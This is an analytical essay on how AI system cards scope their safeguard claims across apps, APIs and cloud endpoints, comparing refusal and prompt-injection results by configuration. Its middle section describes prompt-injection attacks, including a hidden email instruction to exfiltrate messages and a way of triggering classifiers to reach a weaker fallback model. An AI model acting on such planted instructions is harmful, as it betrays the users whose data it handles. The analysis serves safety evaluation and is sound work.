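# How system cards state which products and endpoints their safeguard claims cover

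## What a system card describes, and the ways it can state scope

A system card is a document that an AI developer publishes alongside a new model to report the tests it ran, the risks it found and the safeguards it put in place. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, and OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, both publish them, and recent ones can run past 200 pages. Much of what outsiders know about a model's safeguards comes from these documents.

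People reach the same model by several routes, though, and a safeguard can run on one route and be missing from another. For one recent model the routes were four paid tiers of ChatGPT, OpenAI's own API, Microsoft Azure and AWS Bedrock, according to the launch page, OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*. Any such route is a surface, and most surfaces belong to one of these types:

- A first-party app is a product that the developer runs itself, such as ChatGPT, claude.ai or Google's Gemini app.
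- A developer API is the developer's own programming interface, through which other companies build products on the model.
- A cloud-partner endpoint is the same model served through another company's cloud, such as Amazon Bedrock, Google Cloud or Microsoft Foundry.

An enterprise contract is a set of negotiated terms rather than a separate technical route. It usually covers the app, the API or both, and can change what the developer stores and which filters apply.

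A scope statement is wording that specifies which products, endpoints and users a safeguard covers. Many safeguard claims have no scope statement, or have one that takes some work to interpret.

### What stands between the weights and the user

A trained model is a large file of numbers called weights. Up to five layers of protection sit between that file and a person typing a question, and different parties control them.

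The first safeguards are added during training. Anthropic's *Building safeguards for Claude* (2025) describes safeguards staff working with the teams that fine-tune the model, so that Claude learns to decline requests for malicious code or fraudulent content. This produces refusal behavior, which is the model's own tendency to turn down harmful requests without an outside filter.

A system prompt is a set of instructions that the product's operator places before the conversation. Anthropic writes the one on claude.ai, while API customers can write their own or leave it out.

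A blocking classifier is a separate program that reads traffic in real time and can stop a request or an answer. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* defines classifiers as smaller automated AI systems that detect when someone asks the main model for certain things. Some products respond to a flag with a fallback, in which an older or less capable model answers instead of the one the user chose.

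Developers can review stored traffic to catch misuse that no single message would reveal. One of Anthropic's methods is to summarize individual interactions and then analyze the summaries for signs that an account is, say, running an influence operation. This works only if the traffic is stored, and some customers have zero data retention, a contract term under which the developer does not store their prompts and outputs. The blogger thezvi noted in *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* that users must allow 30 days of retention to get access to Claude Fable 5, which was released in June 2026.

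The last layer is account enforcement, which consists of warnings, suspensions and bans. Anthropic's *System Trust and Reporting* (2026) reports that the company banned 11.4 million accounts between January and June 2026. Users filed about 398,000 appeals, and Anthropic reversed about 42,000 bans. A ban is precise on a first-party app because an account there usually belongs to one person. On the API, an account may belong to a company with a million users of its own, and the developer may have no way to remove just one of them.

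The usual division of control looks like this, though individual contracts depart from it.

| Layer | First-party app | Developer API | Enterprise contract | Cloud-partner endpoint |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training | Developer | Developer | Developer | Developer |
| System prompt | Developer | Customer | Developer in the app, sometimes with the customer's additions; customer on the API | Customer |
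| Blocking classifiers | Developer | Developer, sometimes with settings the customer can change | Developer, who may grant an exemption | Depends on the agreement between the two companies |
| Later review of stored traffic | Developer | Developer, if it stores the traffic | Developer, unless the contract provides for zero data retention | Depends on which company stores the traffic |
| Account enforcement | Developer, against a person | Developer, against the customer; the customer polices its own users | Developer, against the customer; the customer's administrators manage staff accounts | Mostly the partner, which holds the account |

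An exemption is permission for a vetted customer to use a model without some of its blocking classifiers.

### A rule of inference

The table suggests that the scope of a safeguard claim depends on where the safeguard runs. Refusal behavior is present wherever the model's weights are deployed, though system prompts alter it. A safeguard that runs outside the weights covers only the products and endpoints where someone has installed it.

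The argument for the rule rests on where each safeguard resides. Training puts the tendency to refuse into the model's weights, so it is present on any server that loads them, whether the server belongs to Anthropic or Amazon. A classifier has its own weights and code, and it has no effect until an engineer routes requests through it in each place where the model runs.

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 covers two current offerings with identical weights. Fable 5.1 is open to the general public and has classifiers that block high-risk work in biology and cybersecurity. Mythos 5.1 relaxes some of those blocks for vetted users. It also powers Claude Security, a product that scans code for vulnerabilities, which Anthropic sells to every Claude Enterprise customer. So what a person can get from these weights depends heavily on which product they use.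 Safeguards also varied across internal platforms. From May 2025 to April 2026, Anthropic's biology classifiers did not run on the platforms where contractors rate its models' answers, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*.

The clause about system prompts matters because refusal behavior is present on every surface but varies in strength. Anthropic found that the model handled harmful requests better with the safety instructions from claude.ai's system prompt than on the API with no system prompt, and it had reported the same effect for Claude Opus 5. In child safety tests of the newer model, some troubling answers occurred mainly on the API, and Anthropic encouraged API developers to write safeguards into their own system prompts. Results measured in the app will therefore probably overstate how well the model handles harmful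 requests on the API.

There are some harder cases.

- **Probes.** The first stage of Anthropic's cyber filter is a probe, a small detector that reads the model's internal activations (the intermediate numbers the model computes while it works) instead of the text. That sounds like part of the model. It isn't in the weights, however, and the operator of the server has to run it, so it belongs with the classifiers.
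- **Steering.** Anthropic can add instructions to the system prompt automatically when a classifier detects a likely attempt to produce spam or malware. The model's own response then does the protecting, but an outside program triggers it. This also covers only the surfaces where the outside program runs.
- **Retrained versions.** Developers keep "helpful-only" versions of their models for testing, without the trained refusals. Those are different weights, so they are no exception to the rule, but the name of the model may be the same.

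A classifier covers only the surfaces where someone has installed it, but that can be all of them. A developer can install a classifier once, at a point through which all of its own traffic passes, and so cover both the app and the API. Readers therefore need evidence of coverage for each surface, but the rule gives them no reason to assume that coverage is narrow.

### The documents

The evidence is spread over several kinds of document. Fakier's *System Cards Go Hard* repeats the traditional distinction that a model card describes the model itself and a system card describes the model as deployed. Developers use the terms more loosely, so a document's label is weak evidence of its scope. Google uses "model card" for the shorter document that accompanies its releases. OpenAI's *Deployment safety* index contains system cards for products (ChatGPT Images 2.6), addenda for updated models, and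 a model card for a classifier that detects child abuse images and is itself part of a safeguard.

A safety framework is a developer's standing policy on which dangerous capabilities trigger which safeguards. Anthropic's is the Responsible Scaling Policy, and the company also has a Frontier Compliance Framework for its legal obligations in California and the European Union. OpenAI's is the Preparedness Framework, which tracks biological and chemical risk, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. A framework explains why a safeguard exists, but readers generally need a document about a particular model or product to find out where it runs.

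Anthropic also publishes risk reports, which evaluate how far its AI systems pose catastrophic risks given their capabilities and the measures in place. It released the first one under version 3 of its Responsible Scaling Policy in February 2026. A risk report covers all of the company's models and explains the safeguards in depth, while a system card comes out with each model and records what has changed. The August 2026 risk report covers models and actions as of July 15. Fable 5.1 came out on September 1, and its system card mostly lists the biological safeguards in a sentence ("real-time classifier guards, access controls for guard exemptions" and so on) and refers readers to the risk report for the reasoning. Someone who reads only the system card could think Anthropic had left out an explanation that is in the risk report.

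### Five forms of scope statement

A universal scope statement, taken at face value, is the strongest form, because a reader can infer that no surface is exempt. The Fable 5.1 card makes one when it describes Anthropic's cyber probe as "screening all traffic". The passage explains how Anthropic protects Fable 5.1, so "all traffic" most naturally means all traffic to that model, not all traffic to the weights it shares with Mythos 5.1. The word "all" also applies only to the probe, since the second stage, a larger classifier that helps decide whether to block, receives only the traffic that the probe has flagged as related to cybersecurity.

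OpenAI's *Safety overview GPT-6 Astra* makes a universal claim with clearer limits. It says the company added monitoring for misaligned behavior to "all tool-using inference involved in our external deployment of Astra". This excludes chat without tools and use inside OpenAI. It is unclear whether "our external deployment" includes Azure and Bedrock, where other companies sell the model, so a Bedrock customer can't tell from this sentence whether the monitoring covers their use.

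The most useful way to state a safeguard's scope is to list the surfaces it covers. The *ChatGPT Images 2.5 System Card* says OpenAI is incorporating SynthID, an invisible image watermark from Google DeepMind, "through ChatGPT, Codex, and the OpenAI API" (Codex is OpenAI's coding product). A reader can infer that the watermark is used on each named surface. For an unnamed surface, such as a partner's cloud, the better guess is that it is not used, since OpenAI was evidently listing the surfaces it covers. This is only a guess, because lists go out of date and OpenAI may have had only its own products in mind. A list of places where a model is sold, like the one on the GPT-6 Astra launch page or those in Google's model cards, does not state the scope of any safeguard.

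A **hedged** statement uses wording such as "most interfaces" or "many of our products". It shows that the writer knew of an exception, or at least wanted room for one, but it does not tell the reader which surface is the exception or whether that surface is stricter or looser. Anthropic writes that "on most interfaces" Fable 5.1 falls back to Claude Opus 4.8 when the classifiers flag a request. This does not necessarily mean that flagged requests go through on the remaining interfaces. For the earlier Fable 5, the API was the exception, and it was stricter by default. *Claude Fable 5’s Benchmark Problems*, an article on independent tests of that model, reports that a flag in Claude Code (Anthropic's coding tool) switched the user to Opus 4.8, while the same flag on the API produced a refusal unless the developer had enabled fallback. If Fable 5.1 works the same way, the hedge concerns what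 happens after a request is blocked, and the blocking itself may apply on every interface.

A system card can state scope by **the configuration tested**. The developer describes how it set up the model for a test, and the reader has to work out which product or endpoint that setup resembles. Anthropic obtained its cyber capability results from Mythos 5.1 "with safeguards off, via the API". This is good practice for measuring what the weights can do, but the results don't show what a Fable 5.1 user can do on the same API, where the classifiers are on.

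With this form, readers have to pay attention to names, because "Mythos 5.1" and "Fable 5.1" change meaning between chapters of the same card. In the introductory material, Mythos 5.1 "has no safeguards" and Fable 5.1 has them. In the chapter on harmful requests, Anthropic ran everything without the additional production safeguards. The two names are interchangeable there unless the text distinguishes them, in which case "Mythos 5.1" means the API with no system prompt and "Fable 5.1" means claude.ai with one. A refusal rate for "Fable 5.1" in that chapter therefore does not measure the product the public uses, which also has classifiers. Anthropic states all of this openly, but a reader who goes straight to a table will miss it.

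A developer may describe a safeguard without naming any product or endpoint it covers. The reader can infer that it presumably covers the product in the document's title. If the safeguard is trained refusal, it probably also works to some degree on other products and endpoints. If it is a filter, the reader needs a second document to find out where else it applies.

### Known abuse images and "first-party services"

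In *System Trust and Reporting*, Anthropic writes that it uses hash matching and classifiers to detect and report child sexual abuse material "on our first-party services". The words "first-party services" limit the scope of the claim. A hash is a short fingerprint computed from a file. The system compares each uploaded image's hash with databases of hashes of known abuse images.

Hash matching works entirely outside the model's weights, by comparing an uploaded file with a database. If a customer sends an image to Claude on another company's cloud, the matching happens only if somebody has built it there. In its sentence, Anthropic doesn't claim that anybody has, and it doesn't rule out that the cloud company runs its own check. The model's trained refusal to help with the sexual exploitation of children would still be present there, but refusal doesn't match a file against a database or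 send a report to the authorities.

It is unclear whether "first-party" services include Anthropic's own API. Claude.ai is plainly a first-party service, and Bedrock plainly isn't. Anthropic runs the API, so the term literally includes it. But many people use "first-party" for a company's own apps, as opposed to what customers build, which would exclude the API. In 2025 Anthropic used the phrase "first-party products", which slightly favors the narrower reading. Anthropic repeats that phrase in a document on its compliance with the EU's Digital Services Act, directly after saying, without that limit, that it detects violations of its usage policy "across user interactions in real-time". Because only one of these adjacent claims is restricted, the restriction is probably deliberate, and hash matching probably has a narrower reach than the general classifiers, though the exact boundary is uncertain.

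The limit in the 2025 sentence applies only to hash matching, while the 2026 sentence extends it to the classifiers that look for previously unknown abuse images.

Between January and June 2026, Anthropic sent 15,079 reports to NCMEC, the US clearinghouse for reports of child sexual exploitation. Of these, 12,614 came from hash matching, 2,018 came from the classifier for new material, and 193 concerned other kinds of exploitation, such as grooming. The page has no explanation for the other 254. Anthropic does not break the total down by surface. Since about 84% of the reports came from a method that Anthropic claims only for first-party services, the total does not show how often people upload child sexual abuse images to Claude through other companies' clouds.

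### A card named after a product

OpenAI's *ChatGPT Images 2.0 System Card*, published on April 21, 2026, for a new image generator, does not say which products and endpoints its safeguards cover. Most of the card concerns filters. Classifiers first refuse requests that violate policy before they reach the image model. A second system, which OpenAI calls a safety reasoning model, then checks the text and images going into the generator and the finished picture coming out, and can block either. OpenAI applies a special policy for biological risks to "all ChatGPT Images 2.0 inputs and outputs". It also uses offline review and account suspensions.

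OpenAI tested the model and its filters using prompts written to elicit forbidden images. In the standard mode, 685 of 3,112 generated images (22.0%) violated policy. The filters caught 658 of those, so 27 would have reached a user, or 0.9% of all images generated. In "thinking" mode, where the model reasons before drawing, it had been trained to turn many bad requests into harmless pictures, and 464 of 6,944 images (6.7%) violated policy. After filtering, 58 would have reached a user, or 0.8% of the total.

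| Share of images that violated policy | Before filters | After filters |
|---|---|---|
| Standard mode | 22.0% | 0.9% |
| Thinking mode | 6.7% | 0.8% |

The two modes would not be equally safe on a surface without the filters, although they look equally safe in the last column. By these figures, standard mode would deliver about 25 times as many forbidden images without the filters as with them, and thinking mode about 8 times as many. The prompts were deliberately adversarial, so none of these percentages describe ordinary use. It therefore matters a good deal which surfaces have the filters, but the card does not mention the API.

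OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-image-2* announced that developers could use the model in the API and in Codex. OpenAI's API reference lists a version whose name, gpt-image-2-2026-04-21, includes the card's publication date. The API also has filters in some form. OpenAI's developer guide, *Image generation*, states that "all prompts and generated images are filtered" and explains how to handle an error that shows whether the block came at the input or the output stage. The card's silence about API filtering therefore did not mean that the API was unfiltered.

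But the card does not cover the API's `moderation` parameter. Developers can set it to `auto`, the default, or to `low`, which OpenAI describes only as "less restrictive filtering". The API reference lists this parameter for gpt-image-2, and the guide lists it for the newer 2.5 models. OpenAI describes `auto` as limiting "certain categories of potentially age-inappropriate content", so perhaps `low` loosens filtering only for those categories and leaves the biological policy unchanged, but this is unclear from the guide. OpenAI also doesn't state in the card whether the filters that caught 96.1% of violating images in the standard mode were those of ChatGPT, of the API at `auto`, or of some test setup.

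A little evidence suggests that the filters differ between surfaces in practice and that, unexpectedly, the API's may be stricter than ChatGPT's. In a post on OpenAI's forum, *API Issue*, a developer complained that gpt-image-2 with `moderation` set to `low` rejected requests that ChatGPT always accepted. The developer thought that either the model was producing bad images or the API's moderation was much stricter. This is one complaint about one kind of request, so I wouldn't put much weight on it.

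The successor card, for Images 2.5, partly closes the gap. In it, OpenAI attributes the layers of protection to "GPT-Image-2.5-Sunburst", the model name developers use in the API, whereas the earlier card used the name of the ChatGPT product. This suggests that the filters also apply when the model is used through the API. However, OpenAI still doesn't name any surfaces for the filters, although it names three for the watermark. It also limits its test results to "the model and safeguard configurations evaluated" without identifying the `moderation` setting it used.

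## Refusal and attack results depend on the configuration tested

Claude's test results differ between configurations, so it matters when a card doesn't identify the one tested. For its September 2026 card on Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, Anthropic ran the same tests on the same weights in more than one configuration and printed the results side by side.

Anthropic launched the successors to 5.1 on November 9 with *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), and they are again one model in two forms. Their card still appears to have chapters on harmful requests and prompt injection, based on the outline of Zvi Mowshowitz's review, *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (2026). The figures below are for 5.1 and may not hold for the newer model.

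### Two columns for one set of weights

Anthropic's main refusal test uses single messages. The harmful prompts cover 16 policy areas in seven languages. The score is the harmless response rate, the share of these prompts where the answer did not help with the requested harm. A second set, of acceptable prompts on the same sensitive subjects, gives the over-refusal rate, the share the model wrongly declined.

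Anthropic reports each score in two columns, one for the API with no system prompt and one for claude.ai with a near-final version of the app's system prompt. Neither column includes production safeguards such as real-time probes and offline monitoring, so the difference between them is roughly the effect of the system prompt.

| Model | Harmless rate, API | Harmless rate, claude.ai | API failures per claude.ai failure | Over-refusal, API | Over-refusal, claude.ai |
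|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fable 5.1 | 94.67% | 99.53% | 11.3 | 0% | 0.34% |
| Opus 5 | 96.34% | 98.54% | 2.5 | 0.09% | 0.47% |
| Sonnet 5 | 96.67% | 99.20% | 4.2 | 0.59% | 1.54% |
| Fable 5 | 96.94% | 99.54% | 6.7 | 0.01% | 0.59% |
| Mythos 5 | 97.09% | not offered | – | 0.03% | not offered |

Fable 5.1 scored 94.67% on the API and 99.53% on claude.ai, which means it gave harmful answers to 5.33% of prompts on the API and 0.47% on claude.ai. The API failure rate is about 11 times the claude.ai rate. Anthropic's margins of error are 0.73 percentage points for the API score and 0.08 for the claude.ai score, and taking both to their limits gives a ratio between about 8 and 16. The difference is therefore far too large to be noise.

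The ranking changes too. Fable 5.1 is last of the five models on the API. On claude.ai it is 0.01 points behind Fable 5, which makes them level for any practical purpose. Opus 5 beats Fable 5.1 by 1.67 points in one column and loses to it by 0.99 in the other, so someone who claims that either model is safer than the other has to name the configuration. (Fable 5 and Mythos 5 are themselves one model in two forms. The 0.15-point gap between their API scores is presumably noise, and a useful guide to how small a difference is worth interpreting.)

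Many of the failures are milder than "harmful answer" suggests. Anthropic attributes most of Fable 5.1's shortfall against Opus 5 on the API to questions about illegal drugs, and smaller shares to questions about disordered eating and targeted violence. The model tended to refuse the explicit request but then give related practical details. In one case it declined to name a dose for an injection, then described how to make injecting safer. Anthropic deliberately grades strictly, and many of the answers it counted as failures discouraged drug use.

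The system prompt removes 4.86 harmful answers per 100 harmful prompts, but it also adds 0.34 mistaken refusals per 100 acceptable ones. If acceptable requests on these subjects outnumber harmful ones by more than about 14 to 1, which seems likely in ordinary use, the prompt causes more mistaken refusals than it prevents harmful answers. The prompt can still be worthwhile, because most mistaken refusals do little damage. But a company that runs a drug-information service for clinicians, for example, might reasonably not want claude.ai's instructions.

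The gaps between the API and claude.ai are wider in long conversations where a simulated user gradually steers toward harm. Fable 5.1 behaved appropriately throughout 60% of suicide and self-harm conversations on the API and 94% on claude.ai. For child safety, the figures were 84% and 100%. Election integrity is an exception, because the model scored 90% on the API and 88% on claude.ai, a difference within the margins of error.

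Self-harm is also the clearest example of how such a gap arises. Before launch, Anthropic's policy experts noticed that the model sometimes validated self-harm as a way of coping by acknowledging that it can bring relief. Anthropic partly fixed this in the app by adding language to claude.ai's system prompt that steers the model away from calling self-harm effective, even when the user says so first. But editing a system prompt does not change the model's weights, and Anthropic's *System Prompts* page states that updates to the prompt for claude.ai and the mobile apps do not apply to the API. API customers therefore got the model without the correction.

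### What neither column measures

A company that builds a tutoring app or a customer-service bot on the API will usually write its own system prompt, so its users get neither the bare model nor claude.ai's instructions. If that prompt doesn't address safety, the API column is a reasonable first estimate, though the true figure could be worse. Anthropic found that the model accepts unverifiable claims of authorization somewhat more readily than Opus 5, and system prompts are a natural place for such claims ("all users of this service are licensed professionals"). Reviewers also thought the model was somewhat more easily swayed than Mythos 5 by framings that make a harmful request look legitimate, such as an academic exercise, and many real products use such framings for innocent reasons.

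Fable 5.1's two columns also contain no measurements from a cloud partner's platform. Fable 5.2 is available through Amazon Web Services, Google Cloud and Microsoft Foundry, according to Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* page. The trained refusals should carry over to these platforms because they are in the weights. The API column is the closer guide for the partners' customers, because claude.ai's system prompt applies only on claude.ai.

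Anthropic gives no overall figure for the API with its production classifiers on, which is the configuration API customers use. It reports that its layered safeguards helped offset the model's regressions in long conversations, and that safeguards such as the cyber classifiers reduced how often the model gave technical help with systems for producing abuse imagery. It doesn't put a number on either effect.

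The production figure is probably better than 94.67% for biological weapons and hacking, which have dedicated classifiers. It is less clear that it is better for drugs and disordered eating, where Fable 5.1 scored furthest below Opus 5, because the biology and cyber classifiers were not built for those subjects. A classifier can occasionally make results worse. In Anthropic's alignment tests, the older fallback models answered some requests that Mythos 5.1 would have refused by itself, and Fable 5.1 with fallback on measured slightly less aligned than the bare model. Anthropic adds that the older models may be less capable of giving dangerous help, so a lower score here does not necessarily mean more danger.

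Claude Code is also outside the two columns and has a separate test. Anthropic gave the model 61 malicious requests, such as writing malware, ten times each, with Claude Code's system prompt and tools but without the safeguards that may be present in deployment. The model refused 90.3% of the time, which leaves about 59 failures in 610 runs. The results table labels the model "Mythos 5.1", so a reader could wrongly assume the test used the API with no system prompt. Anthropic reported that Claude Opus 5.5, released three weeks later, had the lowest refusal rate on malicious agent tasks of any model it compared, again without production safeguards. Neither result measures how often malicious requests succeed in Claude Code as sold.

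Anthropic advises API developers to add safeguards that the bare model lacks. Besides its advice on child safety, it encourages them to apply safeguards comparable to claude.ai's wherever users may be in distress. Anthropic makes this easier by publishing its consumer system prompts, from which developers can adapt the relevant passages. It is unknown how well those passages work in a different product with different instructions, so a developer who needs to know would have to test them.

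### Hidden instructions and the older model behind the label

The refusal tests concern a user who wants something harmful. In a prompt injection attack, the user is innocent, and a third party hides an instruction in material that an AI agent will read during a task. Anthropic gives the example of an email with a hidden instruction to forward the last month of internal messages. When the user asks for a summary of the inbox, the agent reads the instruction and, if the attack works, sends the messages to the attacker. An attacker can send the same email to a thousand inboxes and can compromise every agent that summarizes it.

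Anthropic's main extra defense is a set of prompt injection probes, which inspect what a tool returns before the model acts on it. The company says it runs them "across many of our products" but doesn't list those products. Other parts of the card show that the probes always run in Claude Cowork, one of Anthropic's agent products, and in auto mode, now the default in Claude Code. Auto mode also adds a classifier that blocks dangerous actions. The card has no similar statement about the API, so a developer building an agent there would be wise to plan around the results measured without probes.

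The tests below cover Fable 5.1 with its biology and cyber classifiers on, so flagged requests went to an older model. "Scenarios broken" counts the scenarios in which at least one attempt succeeded.

| Test | Successful attempts, no extra defense | Successful attempts, extra defense on | Scenarios broken, without and with defense | Share of responses from an older model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coding, original attacker | 9.26% | 2.05% | 31 and 18 of 40 | 95% |
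| Coding, stronger attacker | 56.87% | 12.80% | 38 and 36 of 40 | about 64% |
| Computer use | 0.07% | 0.07% | 2 and 2 of 14 | 10% |
| Browser use in Claude Cowork | 2.64% | 0% | 10 and 0 of 110 | 16% |

The extra defense is the probes in the first three tests and auto mode in the browser test.

The attacker in the coding tests is Shade, an automated system made by the security company Gray Swan. Gray Swan trained it on the 40 test scenarios against earlier Claude models, then ran it unchanged against the latest ones with 200 attempts per scenario. This setup favors the attacker. Real attackers usually don't know the details of the system they are targeting, and repeated attempts make them more likely to be noticed.

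Against the original attacker, the probes cut successful attempts by nearly four fifths, but the number of scenarios broken fell only from 31 to 18. Against the stronger attacker, the probes again cut successful attempts by more than three quarters, but the attacker still eventually broke 36 of the 40 scenarios. The attempt rate is more useful to someone worried about one poisoned web page, and the scenario count to someone facing a persistent attacker.

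The first row, labeled "Fable 5.1", in effect measures Claude Opus 4.8, which produced 95% of the valid responses because the cyber classifier flagged so much of the traffic. Attacks succeeded against 9.77% of the requests that Opus 4.8 served and none of the 369 that Fable 5.1 answered itself. Taking 95% of 9.77% gives 9.28%, almost exactly the row's overall rate. That rate is about thirty times the 0.3% for Claude Sonnet 5 with thinking enabled. Anthropic attributes almost all of the gap to the fallback to Opus 4.8, since Sonnet 5 never fell back.

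With the stronger attacker, about 64% of requests went to Opus 4.8, and again every successful attack was among them. The overall success rate was 56.87%, so attacks that reached Opus 4.8 must have succeeded nearly nine times in ten. Fable 5.1 answered 2,826 requests itself, and none of those attacks succeeded.

The evidence from those 2,826 requests is encouraging, but it doesn't establish that Fable 5.1 alone is close to immune, because the requests are not a random sample. They include only what the cyber classifier let through. The classifier may well have diverted the injected instructions that looked most like hacking, which could include the most effective ones. A fair test of the model alone would turn off the fallback and send every request to the model.

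Anthropic installed the cyber classifier to stop users from misusing a very capable model, but in these tests it handed innocent users' work to a model that was more vulnerable to hidden instructions. If the injected text itself can trigger the classifier, an attacker could include suspicious-looking material to reach that model. Anthropic says it is working on how the classifiers interact.

The effect also depends on the surface. Anthropic explains that for Fable 5.2, most Claude apps reroute flagged queries automatically, while API customers have to configure fallback themselves. If Fable 5.1 works the same way, the 9.26% applies to users of those apps and to API customers who have set up fallback. Without fallback, flagged API requests would presumably be refused, as they were with Fable 5. That would eliminate the successful attacks in this test, but also nearly all of the useful work.

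Anthropic ties the tested configuration to a product most closely in its browser-use test. It ran the model inside Claude Cowork in 110 environments, with ten attack attempts in each, and 29 of the 1,100 attempts succeeded with the extra defenses off. Anthropic warns that this configuration does not exist in Cowork and that it turned the probes off only for comparison. With auto mode on, no attack succeeded. Cowork users can also turn auto mode off, which keeps the probes but removes the classifier that checks outgoing actions. Neither result covers that configuration.

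Most successful attacks here also involved fallback, although fallback was much rarer. Opus 4.8 took over in 11% of attempts (about 121), and 20 of these succeeded, or roughly 17%. Attempts that stayed with Fable 5.1 throughout succeeded less than 1% of the time.

### Comparisons with other companies' models

Anthropic compares Claude with other developers' models on a benchmark that Gray Swan built with model developers and with government AI institutes in the UK and the US. The benchmark has 37 scenarios in coding, tool use and computer use, and 1,804 attacks that Gray Swan chose from public competitions because they worked against many different models. An attacker with 15 tries succeeded 1.0% of the time against Fable 5.1. The lowest rate for another company's model was 9.2%, for Google's Gemini 3.7 Flash, and most others were between 24% and 53%.

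These numbers come from different configurations. Gray Swan tested the latest Claude models without prompt injection probes but with the standard blocking classifiers and fallback. Anthropic believes Gray Swan tested rival models on their public endpoints, which "may or may not include additional safeguards". Nobody outside those companies can tell which models this difference favors. If the rivals' endpoints had special defenses against injection, Claude did better with less protection, and the gap between the models themselves is larger than the results show. If the endpoints had no external filters, Claude had a layer of protection that the other models lacked.

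The extra layer doesn't seem to have made much difference here. Attacks succeeded in one of the 1,653 runs that fell back to an older model and in four of the 5,471 that Fable 5.1 handled itself, which are practically the same rate. A difference between 1% and 24% is hard to explain by configuration alone, so Claude's lead over most rivals is probably real. Its lead over Gemini 3.7 Flash is smaller, and an unknown difference in safeguards could account for a larger share of it.

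Models that were targets in Gray Swan's competitions tend to do worse on the benchmark because contestants tailored their attacks to them, so Anthropic now leaves those models out of the comparison. The remaining scores still don't all cover the same tasks. Gray Swan did not test Alibaba's Qwen 3.8 on computer use, where most of the successful attacks on Fable 5.1 occurred.

Low scores on this benchmark are weak evidence of resistance to attackers who adapt. Opus 4.8, the main fallback model, answered some of the requests in every one of these tests. Attacks succeeded against the fallback responses about 0.06% of the time on the benchmark, 9.77% with the original Shade attacker and nearly 90% with the stronger one. These rates aren't directly comparable, because the tasks differed and Opus 4.8 may have been among the earlier models that Gray Swan used to train Shade. But the range is so wide,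 for what is largely the same model, that an attack success rate is uninformative without a description of the attacker.

Anthropic now requires external evaluations to run with its blocking classifiers on, as a security measure, so outside testers are also losing the ability to check the model without them. Independent results for Fable models will be closer to what the public uses, which is an improvement for customers. But they will be less useful for finding out how the weights behave by themselves, and readers will depend on Anthropic for that information.

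### How long Anthropic has reported results this way

VentureBeat reported that an Anthropic card of February 5, 2026, almost seven months before the Fable 5.1 card, broke down prompt injection success rates by surface, number of attempts and whether safeguards were on. In computer use, attackers with 200 attempts succeeded 78.6% of the time without safeguards and 57.1% with them. These percentages equal 11 and 8 out of 14, and the September computer-use test also has 14 scenarios, so they are probably the shares of scenarios in which at least one attack succeeded. If so, the comparable figure for Fable 5.1 is 2 of 14, which would be a large improvement, although the attacker may have changed between the two tests.

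It is harder to tell which card introduced two-column reporting for refusals. Anthropic wrote in its September card that it would "continue to report two configurations", so the practice is older than that card. It was evidently in place by July 24, when Anthropic published the Claude Opus 5 card, because the September tests largely follow that card's methods. In the June card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5, Anthropic wrote that updates to claude.ai's system prompt had largely dealt with certain weaknesses. This suggests that it was already comparing the model with and without the prompt, and the columns may be older still.

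Anthropic also wrote in June that it was working to fix those weaknesses in training for future releases. On the single-turn test, the next Fable model depended more on the system prompt, which raised the score by 2.60 points for Fable 5 and 4.86 for Fable 5.1. The difference grew almost entirely because the API score fell. That drop may have had other causes, so it doesn't prove that the June weaknesses persisted, but a reader who saw only the claude.ai column would have missed the decline in the model itself.

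A developer that reports two columns can choose which one to emphasize. *CAISS analysis of Anthropics system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, from the Norwegian research institute Simula, criticizes the June card for a similar choice of emphasis, arguing that Anthropic reported declines in self-harm handling and resistance to prompt injection quietly, beneath a reassuring headline. Simula found comparable regressions in OpenAI's documentation for GPT-5.5 and regards the problem as common to the leading developers. The September summary is less open to this criticism, because Anthropic calls the refusal results "mixed" and reports the decline on single messages before mentioning that claude.ai's system prompt helps.

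Scores from different cards may not be comparable even when the columns have the same names. Anthropic updates its tests and reruns older models, so a model's score can change from one card to the next without any change in the model. The September card was the first in which all the prompt injection tests included fallback, so its results for Fable 5 are not comparable with those from June. Gray Swan also discovered that earlier runs marked "without thinking" for Claude 5 models had used thinking, because Anthropic's API had begun to turn it on whenever a tester didn't specify a setting. Anthropic corrected the affected results in September.

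## Anthropic's biology and cyber classifiers

The classifiers that diverted many of those test requests to Opus 4.8 also distinguish Claude Fable from Claude Mythos. They have done so since Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on June 9, 2026, and still do in version 5.2. Organizations can apply for access to Mythos 5.2 through two verification programs.

### What the two names tell a reader

Because Fable and Mythos have identical weights, any difference between their scores on the same test comes from the safeguards, apart from noise. For 5.1, Anthropic printed both scores in one benchmark table. *The Cage Is in the Table Now* (paddo, 2026) points out that Fable 5.1 scored 5.1 points lower than Mythos on Terminal-Bench, a test of command-line work, and that Anthropic's footnote attributed the gap to the cyber safeguards, although the tasks had nothing to do with hacking. A single score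 for "the model" would have hidden this gap from developers choosing a coding model.

Readers can tell which configuration a result covers only if the labels are correct. Two days after publishing the June card, Anthropic corrected "Mythos" to "Fable" on figures in three sections. Until then, it had attributed those results to a configuration that most readers couldn't use.

Anthropic also uses the name "Mythos" inconsistently. Its *Introducing Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5*, a page for developers, states that Mythos 5 "does not include these classifiers". According to the launch post of the same month, though, Anthropic lifted the safeguards only in some areas. Cyberdefense partners got the model without the cyber safeguards, while biologists were to get it without the biology and chemistry safeguards but with the cyber ones still on. In one passage of the post, Anthropic calls the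 biologists' version Fable 5 with safeguards removed, and in another it calls it Mythos 5. In the September card, Anthropic likewise describes Mythos 5.1 as having "more permissive safeguards" in the summary and "no safeguards" in the introduction. The safest reading is that "Mythos" means at least one group of classifiers is off, and readers have to check which.

Neither name identifies a product or endpoint. Fable 5.1 should have its classifiers wherever Anthropic offers it, but the handling of flagged requests varies by product, and the classifier version sometimes does too.

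### From the probe to the block

Anthropic runs a cyber probe on all traffic and passes whatever it flags to a second classifier, a separate language model. The results from both determine whether the system blocks the conversation. This two-stage design presumably saves money, since the probe reuses numbers that the monitored model has to compute anyway, while a second language model would be expensive to run on every conversation.

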